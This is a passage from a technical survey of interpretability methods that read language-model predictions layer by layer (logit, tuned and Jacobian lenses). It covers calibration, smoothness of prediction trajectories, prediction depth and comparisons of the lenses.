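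One possible explanation is that the calculation gave every bin equal weight, however few predictions it held. For Mistral on Bengali, accuracy was 0.1% and the reported ECE was 0.497, close to the value of about 0.50 that ten equally weighted bins would give if accuracy were zero in each. If the layer-by-layer curves use the same calculation, a few unusually confident predictions could change them substantially. The improvements in Brier score and AUROC would remain, because those metrics do not depend on bins.

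The findings extend partly beyond multiple choice. On mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 solved in writing, the final layer's average ECE outside English was 0.384. Using a single layer chosen on validation data reduced it to 0.251, and LACE reduced it to 0.193. On open-ended factual questions, the reductions were much smaller, from 0.257 to 0.240 with the single layer and 0.211 with LACE. LACE made English calibration worse on both tasks.

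The largest gains at individual layers should be treated with caution because the researchers picked the layer with the lowest ECE after seeing the results. They report an ECE of 0.660 at the last layer and 0.016 at layer 23 on the Bengali mathematics problems, using one measure of confidence. The model solved only 18% of these problems, so an earlier layer's confidence could match that accuracy just by being low, even if it was no higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones.

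### Different results for English

Joshi and colleagues found that ECE on English questions rises and then falls in the late layers, while Zhou and colleagues found that it falls steadily through to the last layer. Both groups tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, so the difference needs explanation. The two studies can't be compared on other languages because Joshi and colleagues tested only English benchmarks.

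The definitions account for much of the difference in early layers. Zhou and colleagues judged every layer by the model's final answer, so Llama 3.1's accuracy on their English questions was 61.2% at every layer. An early layer that gives the final answer almost no probability therefore has an ECE of about 0.61, and the ECE falls as that probability rises. Joshi and colleagues judged each layer by its own answer, so accuracy and confidence could both start low.

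The choice between these two definitions matters much less in late layers, because both give the same confidence and outcome once a layer's top token matches the final layer's. The difference in definitions therefore cannot explain why only one group found a late rise.

Restricting confidence to the answer letters could still affect measured calibration. Suppose a late layer gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.45, the other letters a total of 0.05, and all other tokens 0.50. Its confidence is 0.45 over the whole vocabulary but 0.90 over the letters alone. If the model is right 60% of the time, it looks underconfident by the first measure and overconfident by the second. However, Singh and colleagues found the late rise and fall using the whole vocabulary, so the pattern can occur without the restriction. They also found that the two measures gave similar ECEs at the final layer, but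 they did not report this comparison for the middle layers.

Zhou and colleagues say that they restrict final-layer confidence to the answer options, but their results seem inconsistent with this. Llama 3.1's average confidence on Chinese questions was 0.232, while the highest of four probabilities that add up to one must be at least 0.25. Probability on tokens other than the answer letters may therefore account for some of the apparent underconfidence in other languages.

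Other differences may matter more in the late layers. Zhou and colleagues put eight worked examples in each prompt, while Joshi and colleagues used none. Zhou and colleagues' formula for intermediate readings also omits the final normalisation. If their code does too, a hidden state with a larger norm produces larger logits and higher confidence, even when its direction is unchanged. A steady increase in the norm could then make the English curve smoother. Running both definitions on the same model and prompts, with normalisation, would distinguish between these explanations.

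### Calibration after post-training

Post-training, which teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions, often makes the model overconfident. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to measure how much post-training changed models' probabilities for the answer options at each layer.

When the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same final answer on MMLU, their intermediate readings were similar, but the post-trained version ended with higher confidence. Luo and colleagues call this confidence drift. When the final answers differed, the readings separated sharply at an intermediate layer, which they call process drift.

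Dual-Align, later called DiCal, uses the original model as a guide for calibrating the modified version and needs no correct answers. It learns a temperature, a single number that divides all the final logits. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence without changing the top answer. One part of the training objective matches the two versions' final probabilities. The other matches a measure of how the chosen answer's logit varies across layers after the point where the two versions diverge most sharply.

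| Model | ECE before | ECE with DiCal | ECE with correct answers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

The last column uses ordinary temperature scaling, which fits the temperature to labelled questions. DiCal comes close to it on two of the three models, so the original model is a useful guide when labels are unavailable. In Llama 3.1, matching only the final probabilities gave an ECE of 0.103, and matching only the measure across layers gave 0.061. Matching both gave 0.029, so information from intermediate layers helped choose the temperature.

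The explanation for why this helps is less secure. The measure across layers is computed by applying a softmax over layers to the chosen answer's logits and taking the entropy of the result. Luo and colleagues interpret a low value as rigid, uniform confidence through the later layers. But entropy is highest when the logits are equal at every layer, so a low value means that the logits at one or a few layers are much higher than the others.

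A single temperature only rescales the final logits. This removes much of the average overconfidence, but it cannot undo a change in the model's intermediate computation or restore an answer that post-training has changed.

### Distortion from direct unembedding

The late rise in ECE might come partly from the logit lens rather than from the model. If a later layer always adds length to the residual vector, which reduces the final logits, a logit lens reading taken before that layer will be overconfident, and one taken after it will be better calibrated. The model's final confidence always depends on the added length, so this apparent correction need not mean that the model was ever too confident about its answer.

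A constant preference for some tokens can also distort confidence, as the measurements of marginal bias suggest. Suppose a direct reading gives "True" a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 on every example of a balanced true-or-false task. Its prediction is always "True", which is right half the time, so it is overconfident. But if the probability of "True" is above 0.7 exactly when "True" is right, the hidden state separates the two answers perfectly.

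*Overthinking the Truth* (2023), a study of misleading examples in prompts, corrects for a readout's preference for one label. On a task with two labels, it counts an answer as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. Without this correction, the early-layer accuracy of GPT-J, an open language model, was much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline. The study uses "calibrated" to describe this adjusted accuracy, not a match between confidence and correctness.

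In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used tuned lenses, which are trained readouts, on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They measured the final answer's probability among the answer options, which combines two of the definitions above. It rose abruptly at similar layers for right and wrong answers. After the rise, it was consistently lower for wrong answers, so confidence carried some information about correctness.

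Kim and colleagues describe the top answer as keeping its lead after the jump, with no late fall in confidence. However, averaging over many questions could hide a small fall, and they do not report ECE. A limited search found no published measurement of ECE by layer with a tuned lens.

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so its translator can compensate for a later change in scale, for example by adding length in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. Low ECE with a tuned lens could therefore come from the lens's training rather than from the hidden state alone. But if the tuned lens were still overconfident at late layers on new questions, a simple scale error in the logit lens would probably not explain it.

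Temperature scaling is a simpler test because it changes a layer's confidence without changing its top token. Zhou and colleagues fitted one temperature to the final layer and another to the best intermediate layer, using the same two temperatures for all languages. The table shows ECE on their multilingual MMLU questions and on Belebele, a reading comprehension test.

| Model and test | Final layer | Final layer, rescaled | Best layer | Best layer, rescaled |
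|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, MMLU | 0.224 | 0.234 | 0.143 | 0.137 |
| Aya, MMLU | 0.244 | 0.154 | 0.176 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1, Belebele | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.137 | 0.131 |
| Aya, Belebele | 0.157 | 0.107 | 0.154 | 0.150 |

After rescaling, the intermediate layer kept its advantage in three of the four comparisons, so a difference in overall scale cannot explain all of the multilingual result. In the fourth, Aya on Belebele, rescaling made the final layer clearly better. The layer with the better ECE after rescaling also had the better Brier score in each comparison, so these conclusions do not depend only on the questionable ECE calculation.

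*SpecBound* (2026) gives each layer its own temperature, with higher values in shallow layers to reduce false confidence. It is designed to decide when a model can stop early, so its temperatures do not show how well calibrated each layer is. A more direct test of the late correction would be to fit a temperature at every layer of Phi-2 on one set of questions and measure ECE on another. If the rise and fall in ECE disappeared, differences in scale between the layers' readings would be enough to explain it.

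## Smoothness across depth

Reading every layer gives a prediction trajectory, the sequence of distributions from the first layer to the last. Belrose and colleagues report that tuned-lens trajectories tend to converge smoothly to the final output. Steady convergence is expected under the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that every layer refines the prediction. But "smooth" can mean several things, and a trajectory can be smooth by one measure and not by another.

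### Ways to measure smoothness

Belrose and colleagues check whether perplexity falls at every layer. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) instead measures the KL divergence between the readouts of neighbouring layers, averaged over both directions. Small values mean that the readout changes little from one layer to the next. In that paper, the logit-lens distribution changed rapidly in the final layers. Part of that late change may come from the model converting its prediction into a form that the unembedding matrix can decode.

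Other measures use only the top token at each layer, not the probabilities. Researchers can count how often the top token changes between layers, or record the prediction depth, the layer after which it no longer changes.

Prediction depth does not show whether the correct token ranked first at an earlier layer and then lost that rank. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) applied the logit lens to GPT-2 and measured the gap between the layer where the correct answer first ranked top and the layer where it became final. The prompts contained several documents, only one of which held the answer, and the gap was widest when that document was in the middle.

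The following trajectories are invented examples for a five-layer model reading "The opposite of hot is". They all share the same first and last distributions. Each cell gives the probabilities of "the", "warm" and "cold", in that order.

| Layer | Gradual trajectory | Abrupt trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
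| 4 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 |

If "cold" comes next in the text, the measures are as follows.

| Measure | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy at layers 1 to 5, in bits | 2.32, 2.00, 1.51, 0.74, 0.32 | 2.32, 0.32, 0.74, 0.51, 0.32 |
| Largest KL between neighbouring layers | 0.19 bits | 1.42 bits |
| Changes of top token | 2 | 1 |
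| Prediction depth | Layer 4 | Layer 2 |

The gradual trajectory is smoother when measured by cross-entropy, which falls at every layer, and by step size. The abrupt trajectory is smoother when measured by the number of top-token changes and by prediction depth. A claim that a model's predictions develop smoothly is therefore incomplete without the measure of smoothness used.

Average accuracy can also rise smoothly while predictions at individual positions change abruptly. If ten positions each switch from a wrong to a right top token, one at each of ten successive layers, average accuracy rises by ten percentage points per layer. *Darkness Visible* allows a partial check. In its 12-layer model, the tuned lens's accuracy rose at every layer, from 9.0% after the first to 39.0% after the last, but the right token ranked first at some depth for about 47% of positions. The rising average therefore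 hid losses at roughly 8% of positions, where the right token ranked first at an earlier layer but not after the last.

### Readouts as beliefs

It is tempting to describe a trajectory as a belief that the model revises as it computes. Probability theory puts a condition on this. A coherent forecaster's expected next belief equals its present belief:

average of b(l+1), given b(l) = b(l)

Here b(l) is the probability that the readout at layer l gives to some token. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Suppose a weather forecaster gives rain a 20% chance today and knows that tomorrow's forecast will average 50%. The forecaster already has grounds for saying 50% and should do so now.

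Predictable drift between layers is a reason not to treat the readouts as beliefs. It is weaker evidence that the model itself lacks a coherent belief, because the lens might be decoding one badly.

The whole text is available before the first layer runs and the network's computation is deterministic, so a forecaster with unlimited computing power could work out the final output at once and would have nothing to revise. The comparison with a forecaster makes sense only if the forecaster is still partway through the calculation. At a single position, attention also brings in information that the hidden state did not contain before.

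Some regular patterns are compatible with coherence, such as the usual rise with depth in the probability of the token that ranks first at the last layer. The same would happen with a coherent forecaster, because identifying that token requires information from the last layer. Drift violates coherence only if an observer could predict it from the earlier layers alone.

A coherent trajectory must have zero marginal bias at every layer. Averaging both sides of the equation over all positions shows that each token's average probability must be the same at layer l+1 as at layer l, and so on up to the final output.

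The reverse does not hold. Suppose a readout assigns "yes" a probability of 90% at half of the positions and 10% at the others, while the final output assigns 70% and 30% at the same positions. Both average 50%, so the marginal bias is zero. Yet anyone who sees the readout can predict that 90% will fall by 20 percentage points and 10% will rise by the same amount.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a regression that would detect this:

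change in belief = β₁ · earlier belief + β₀ + error

The slope β₁ should be zero for a coherent forecaster. In the example it is −0.5, so the early readout is too extreme. A positive slope would mean that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. He et al. found positive slopes across many models and tasks, but in the written reasoning of models such as GPT-4o. They used another model to score the belief expressed at each stage. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers. No published study appears to have run the regression on readouts from successive layers.

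The tuned lens's low marginal bias therefore removes one known violation, but the others have not been tested. A readout could pass every test and still be uninformative, like the constant readout that ignores the text.

### Prediction depth and example difficulty

If harder examples need more computation, their top token should settle in a later layer. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur introduced prediction depth in 2021 to measure how difficult an example is for an image classifier. Belrose and colleagues adapted it to language models and compared it with the iteration learned, the earliest training step after which the model's top answer to an example no longer changes.

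They used Pythia 12B, which has 143 evenly spaced public training checkpoints. At each checkpoint they recorded the model's answer to every example in a set of multiple-choice tasks. They then measured prediction depth on the finished model with both lenses. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between prediction depth and iteration learned.

| Task | What it tests | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
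|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | Everyday physics | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| SciQ | Science exams | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 0.498 | 0.277 |
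| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | The same, on a smaller dataset | 0.156 | 0.347 |

Examples that the model learned late also tended to settle in late layers. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation than the logit lens on eight of the eleven tasks. The logit lens did better on the other three, narrowly on MNLI and WinoGrande and clearly on RTE. RTE's evaluation set has only a few hundred examples, so its correlations are less precise.

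The largest differences are on QQP and QNLI, which have only two possible answers. A fixed bias toward one answer could explain the logit lens's negative correlations on these tasks. If its early readings always favour "yes", every example that ends in "yes" gets a low prediction depth, however late in training the model settled on that answer.

A default answer could also inflate the positive correlations. Pythia 12B was right on only 53% of QNLI examples, so many of its answers may reflect a default rather than the content of the question. Answers that match the default could then settle early both in training and across layers. The link with difficulty is more convincing on PiQA, ARC-Easy and SciQ, where the model was right 70–92% of the time. The two lenses gave similar correlations on those tasks.

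An early prediction depth may reflect memorisation rather than text that is generally easy to predict. When Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the tuned lens's predictions became very confident in early layers after the phrase "It was the best of times". They interpret this as a sign of memorisation.

### Certain and uncertain answers

A model might also need more layers for questions on which its predictions are uncertain. Kim and colleagues tested this in their tuned-lens study, using wrong answers as a proxy for uncertainty. They found that the final answer's probability rose abruptly at similar layers for right and wrong answers, and that prediction depth had similar peaks for both. They concluded that uncertainty has little effect on how predictions develop across layers.

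Wrong answers settled slightly later. The paper's table gives 85 correlations between prediction depth and being wrong, one for each combination of model and test; 81 are positive, but 58 are below 0.3. The text gives somewhat different shares, 97% positive and 80% below 0.3, and the conference abstract by Kim and colleagues mentions 12 datasets, while the paper lists 11. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so prediction depth would be a poor way to detect individual errors.

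Kim and colleagues also suggest that more competent models may adapt more to uncertainty. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct, the delay for wrong answers was larger on datasets where the model did better. But the two largest models, Vicuna 13B and Mistral Nemo, showed no significant trend, so the idea is hard to extend to stronger models.

Incorrect answers are an imperfect proxy for uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. Grouping the questions by the entropy of the final output would test the claim more directly, and the result would be stronger if the trajectories still matched.

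### Early guesses and later revisions

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues give the most detailed account of how tuned-lens predictions change with depth in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They propose that models "guess, then refine", meaning that early layers predict common words and later layers replace them with words that suit the context. They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points.

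In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up about 10% of early top predictions and roughly four times that share of the final ones. The final output replaced about 80% of the first-layer predictions of the ten most common tokens, and nearly all of those of rarer tokens.

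The depth at which a token first ranked top also varied with the kind of word. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" reached the top at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. In correct three-token answers from Pythia, the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. This would be expected if the start of an answer largely fixes the rest, as "New" does for "York City". The first token of a longer answer emerged later than a one-token answer when the answer was correct, but not when it was wrong.

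These common words might only be the tuned lens's default output when a hidden state holds little information. Gupta and colleagues tried to rule out this bias in three ways.

Each token's average probability under the tuned lens matched its average in the final output well, even in early layers. This comparison is in effect a test of marginal bias. It shows that the lens does not give common tokens too much probability overall, but a lens that output the same average probabilities in every context would also pass.

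They also argue that a biased lens would favour common words at every layer, since all translators share a training objective. However, a lens should fall back on the average only where information is scarce, mainly in early layers. The observed pattern fits that explanation too.

In a more informative experiment, they retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer word. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in Pythia's early layers. Its prominence therefore doesn't depend simply on how often it appeared in the lens's training data, although they report this test for only one token.

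The flip rate also suggests that early readings contain some information. "The" makes up only 4–5% of the text, so a lens that always predicted it would probably disagree with the final output more than 90% of the time. The actual rate for common tokens is lower, at about 80%. This information could come from the current token alone, because some words make "the" or a comma much more likely to follow.

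The pattern disappears with the logit lens. Most early top predictions come from outside the 1,000 most common tokens, probably because the logit lens decodes early states badly and nearly all of the vocabulary is outside those 1,000. The evidence for early guessing therefore depends heavily on the tuned lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that the tuned lens's advantage in early layers came from its bias term alone, which is the same for every text. So the early "guesses" may reflect the tuned lens's default output more than anything the model does.

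### An untrained model as a control

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, suggest instead that predictions settle in separate steps. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text. The top token tended to settle first, then the second-ranked token, then the third. They propose that the model works on one rank at a time and switches to the next when the current one is fixed.

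To support this, they trained a simple classifier to tell from a hidden state which rank the model was working on. It was right 91% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They argue that such sharp transitions are evidence against gradual refinement.

A control experiment by Lioubashevski and colleagues weakens that interpretation. Tokens also settled roughly in order in a GPT2-XL with random weights, and the classifier was still right 86% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They conclude that the order is built into the architecture, and if so, it is not evidence that the model learned a procedure. The order may have a simpler cause. In a large set of random scores, the gap between first and second place tends to be wider than the gap between second and third, so small later updates are less likely to change the top token.

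They also copied a hidden state from one position to another with the same final top token. If the copied state came from the settling layer or later, the top token at the new position usually settled immediately. If it came from an earlier layer, this almost never happened. This difference follows partly from the definition of settling, since the layer just before the settling layer has a different top token.

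Readouts should tend to approach the final output even if the layers' updates are random, because each hidden state already contains part of the sum that forms the final state, and that share grows with depth. Falling perplexity on real text is better evidence of useful refinement, because random updates would not make the predictions more accurate.

### Whether the tuned lens creates the smoothness

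Every translator learns to reproduce the same final output, so the tuned lens could make unrelated stages of a computation look like gradual refinement of one prediction. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands, its middle layers represent "Italy", and only a late layer uses this to retrieve "Rome". A translator could learn to turn the direction for "Italy" into a high score for "Rome". The prediction trajectory would then move smoothly towards "Rome" before the model had retrieved it.

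Lioubashevski and colleagues raise the related objection that a lens that closely approximates the final top token may hide how the lower-ranked tokens change across layers.

Training also tends to make trajectories coherent. A lens that could use any function of the hidden state would minimise its loss by returning the average final output over all cases with that hidden state. This readout would satisfy the belief condition with respect to the final output, even if the model had nothing like a belief. Coherence in a tuned lens would therefore mostly confirm that its training had worked.

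However, training the lens cannot add information that the hidden state lacks, and no term in the loss links neighbouring layers. When tuned-lens perplexity on new text falls from one layer to the next, the later state contains more information that an affine map can use. The objection does not undermine that finding, but it does challenge the further claim that the model has a next-token prediction at each layer and improves it.

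A trained lens doesn't always produce gradual change. Kim and colleagues measured trajectories that rose abruptly, using translators trained on the usual objective. The logit lens, which needs no training, can also produce a steady curve. In *Darkness Visible*, its average accuracy never fell from one layer to the next, and both lenses showed faster gains in the second half of the model.

Belrose and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't rely on a translator. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss. At every layer, the update pointed in a direction that lowers the loss at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, since cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but 95% of random vector pairs of the same dimension scored above −0.0006. They computed the loss from the direct readout, so the test avoids the trained lens but keeps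 the logit lens's assumption about how to read a state.

They also replaced each of the model's 32 layers in turn with one that makes no change. Only removing the first layer did serious damage. This fits a process of many small refinements, but it would also happen if several layers could do the same job.

Gupta and colleagues checked the timing of tuned-lens readings against the model's behaviour. They copied the hidden state from a film-review prompt into a multiple-choice prompt at the same layer. When they did this in early layers, Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter, but in later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". The change came close to the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. The two layers were also close in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the change too late because words such as "neutral" occupied some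 of the top ranks. This supports the lens's timing for one kind of transition in three models, but it doesn't show that predictions improve gradually before or after that transition.

Further experiments could distinguish gradual computation from smoothness that the lens adds. One would apply a single frozen translator to a block of neighbouring layers, which should work since translators transfer well over short distances. Any change in the readings would then come from the hidden states. Another would train a tuned lens on a small model built to compute its answer in known, separate steps. If the trajectory still rose gradually on individual examples, the lens would be creating the smoothness.

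Questions with an unstated intermediate step allow a more direct test on ordinary models. Researchers could find the earliest layer where the tuned lens ranks "Rome" first and replace the representation of "Italy" with that of "France" there. If the model then answered "Paris", it was still using the country to find the capital, and the lens had produced the answer before the model computed it.

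## The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compares language models with a theory of conscious access in humans. They developed it partly because a tuned lens can give the model's answer before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens estimates which words a hidden state pushes the model towards producing, either immediately or later in the text, rather than trying to predict the next token.

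### From derivatives to a readout

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each entry here gives the change in one number of a late hidden state when one number of an earlier hidden state changes very slightly. Write h(l, t) for the hidden state after layer l at position t. The lens uses one averaged Jacobian per layer:

J(l) = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

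Jacobian lens at layer l = Norm[J(l) h(l)] · W

The average includes later positions because attention carries the effect of a change forward through the text. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one text. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

Two earlier examples show what J(l) can and cannot correct. In the "trumpet" example, a later layer adds the first number of the state to the second. The Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), the same matrix that a translator would need, and the lens gives "trumpet" a probability of 99.8%. In the three-token example, suppose the later layers always add (−2, 1). A small change to the hidden state passes through them unchanged, so the Jacobian is the identity. The lens still gives A a probability of 72%, although the final output favours B.

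The Jacobian lens corrects changes of direction but not constant shifts, which the tuned lens can correct with its bias term. Fitting the Jacobian lens also does not ensure that its probabilities match the model's final output or how often its predictions are correct. Gurnee and colleagues mostly use its token rankings rather than its probabilities.

To fit the lens, they run the model on a sequence of 128 tokens and store the hidden states at every layer. They pick one number in the late hidden state, sum it over all positions, and compute the derivative of that sum with respect to every earlier hidden state. Averaging these derivatives over positions gives one row of each layer's matrix. They repeat this for each number in the late state, then average the matrices over 1,000 sequences. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model in most of their tests, the late state comes from the second-to-last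 layer because including the last one sometimes made readings noisier.

The released code differs slightly from the formula. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sums over later positions instead of averaging, and it skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, where hidden states are unusual. Summing makes no difference if every pair of positions counts equally, because it only multiplies J(l) by a constant that the final normalisation removes.

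Each sequence needs one forward pass and one backward pass for each number in the hidden state, or 4,096 backward passes for Llama 3 8B. A thousand sequences contain only 128,000 tokens, about 1/500 of the tuned lens's training text, but the backward passes would process 524 million tokens. On Sonnet 4.5, a Jacobian lens fitted on just 10 sequences already beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and more data brought modest gains. After fitting, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page has ready-made lenses for open models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

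### Why a derivative differs from a regression

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. He explains the difference between the Jacobian lens and the tuned lens by comparing derivatives with linear regression. When an intermediate state represents basketball, regression gives the best guess of the final state, including whatever the later layers usually compute from basketball. The derivative gives the effect of strengthening that representation slightly, by too little to trigger further nonlinear processing. The tuned lens is not strictly a regression, because it matches output probabilities, but it also learns what tends to follow from a state.

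An example shows how the two can differ. Suppose one number in the hidden state, m, is 1 when the text is about Mars and 0 otherwise. The later layers copy m into the score for "Mars". They also add 1 to the score for "red" whenever m is above 0.5.

| | Score when m = 0 | Score when m = 1 | Regression slope | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mars" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "red" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

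Both scores rise from 0 to 1 as m does, so regression links m equally to both words. But raising m from 1 to 1.01 raises the score for "Mars" by 0.01 and leaves the score for "red" unchanged. The derivative shows what the state already contains, while regression also shows what a later step computes from that state.

This result depends on m never being close to 0.5. If m followed a bell curve centred on 0.5, a few states would be so near the threshold that a tiny change would switch "red" on, and the very steep slopes there would raise the average derivative to equal the regression slope. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show more generally that if hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian is exactly the matrix that least-squares regression would find. They conclude that the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear prediction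 of the model's late hidden states at present and future positions.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how differently the lenses behave in practice. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects that real hidden states are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The late hidden state also depends on other positions in the text. Suppose texts about Mars often contain the word "red", and attention copies it to the current position. Regression will link "red" to m, but the derivative will not, because changing m does not change the copied word.

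Averaging has drawbacks of its own. If a change to the hidden state raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the others, its average effect is zero, and the lens misses a direction that matters in every context. Ostrow and colleagues express the strength of a direction v in the lens as a product:

length of J(l)v = average size of the effect · steadiness over later positions · consistency across contexts

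The last two factors lie between 0 and 1, so the lens favours directions whose effects are large, last over many tokens and are similar in most texts. A document's topic is likely to score well on steadiness, unlike a word's grammatical type. On four open models, the lens's leading directions were more coherent on new text than random directions. This is partly true by definition, since the leading directions are those with the largest product on the text used for fitting, but the test shows that the preference carries over to other text.

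### Three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues measured how well the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses matched the final output of the same model, using KL divergence and top-1 agreement at each layer. The tuned lens matched it best at every depth. The Jacobian lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", because they did not design the lens to anticipate the output.

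They then tested whether each lens could find concepts that the model must compute on the way to an answer. They wrote six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, each a single token that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted next token. The sets covered:

- factual questions with two or more steps
- passages that suggest a concept without naming it
- prompts in other languages
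- arithmetic with several operations
- rhyming poetry
- misspelled words

Each lens was applied at one chosen position per prompt, and a concept counted as found if it ranked among the top k tokens at any layer. The score combines results over a range of k values to avoid depending on a single one, and it equals 1 if a lens always ranks the concept first at some layer.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and unnamed concepts, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and detected almost nothing on the unnamed concepts and the poetry, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break.

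The test's design partly explains the reversal. The intermediate concept always differs from the predicted next token, so a lens that matched the final output perfectly would never rank the concept first. Counting a concept as found at any layer also favours lenses whose readings vary with depth, because they have more chances of a match. These features explain much of the tuned lens's poor result but not the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens, which is not trained to favour the final output. But the test counts only hits, so it does not show how many of the other top-ranked words were irrelevant.

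One multi-step prompt asks for the color of a planet that the model has to identify as Mars. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage depth, from 0 to 100. The Jacobian lens's top-ranked word was "color" early in its useful range, then "Mars", then "red", the order in which a person might solve the problem. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at similar depths but produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

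Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens infers from early signals what kind of token the answer will be, then gives the most likely token of that kind at every later layer. This is plausible, but the readings alone cannot rule out that the model had already computed "red" by layer 38, while also computing "Mars". In further experiments, they removed or swapped each lens's directions. The results favour the Jacobian lens, whose directions affected the model's answers most.

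The results support using a tuned lens to predict the model's output and a Jacobian lens to find intermediate steps. They also show that agreement with the final output is a poor measure of how well a lens reveals those steps.

### Where the lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on ordinary text. A lens in effect assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the hidden state, and the token's score rises as the state moves in that direction. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between two lenses' directions for the same token, averaged over the vocabulary, and the KL divergence and top-1 agreement between the lenses' readings.

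| Depth | Token directions | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Logit and tuned lenses similar (about 0.9), Jacobian lens nearly at right angles to both | Almost no top-1 agreement between any pair |
| About 38–58% | Similarity between Jacobian and logit lenses rises from near 0 to about 0.7 | Still very different |
| About 62–92% | | Jacobian and logit lenses converge, tuned lens remains different |
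| Final few layers | All three nearly identical | All three agree |

In the early layers, the tuned and logit lenses have similar token directions but produce very different readings. The comparison of directions covers only the tuned lens's matrix, not its bias. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias, the KL divergence between the two lenses fell almost to zero. So in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the learned matrix has almost no effect, and the tuned lens's better predictions come from adding the same vector to every hidden state.

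They conclude that the tuned lens's reading does not depend on its input in these layers. Strictly, this is true only of the correction, because the hidden state is still part of the sum, but a large enough bias would make the reading almost the same for every text.

The result may not hold for every tuned lens. Training starts from the identity matrix, so a lens trained too briefly could also end up with a matrix close to it. Training the same lens for longer, or starting it from a different matrix, would show whether the matrix has nothing to learn from early states. For other models, reporting early-layer results for a bias-only lens alongside those for the full lens would be a simple check.

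### The contribution of later positions

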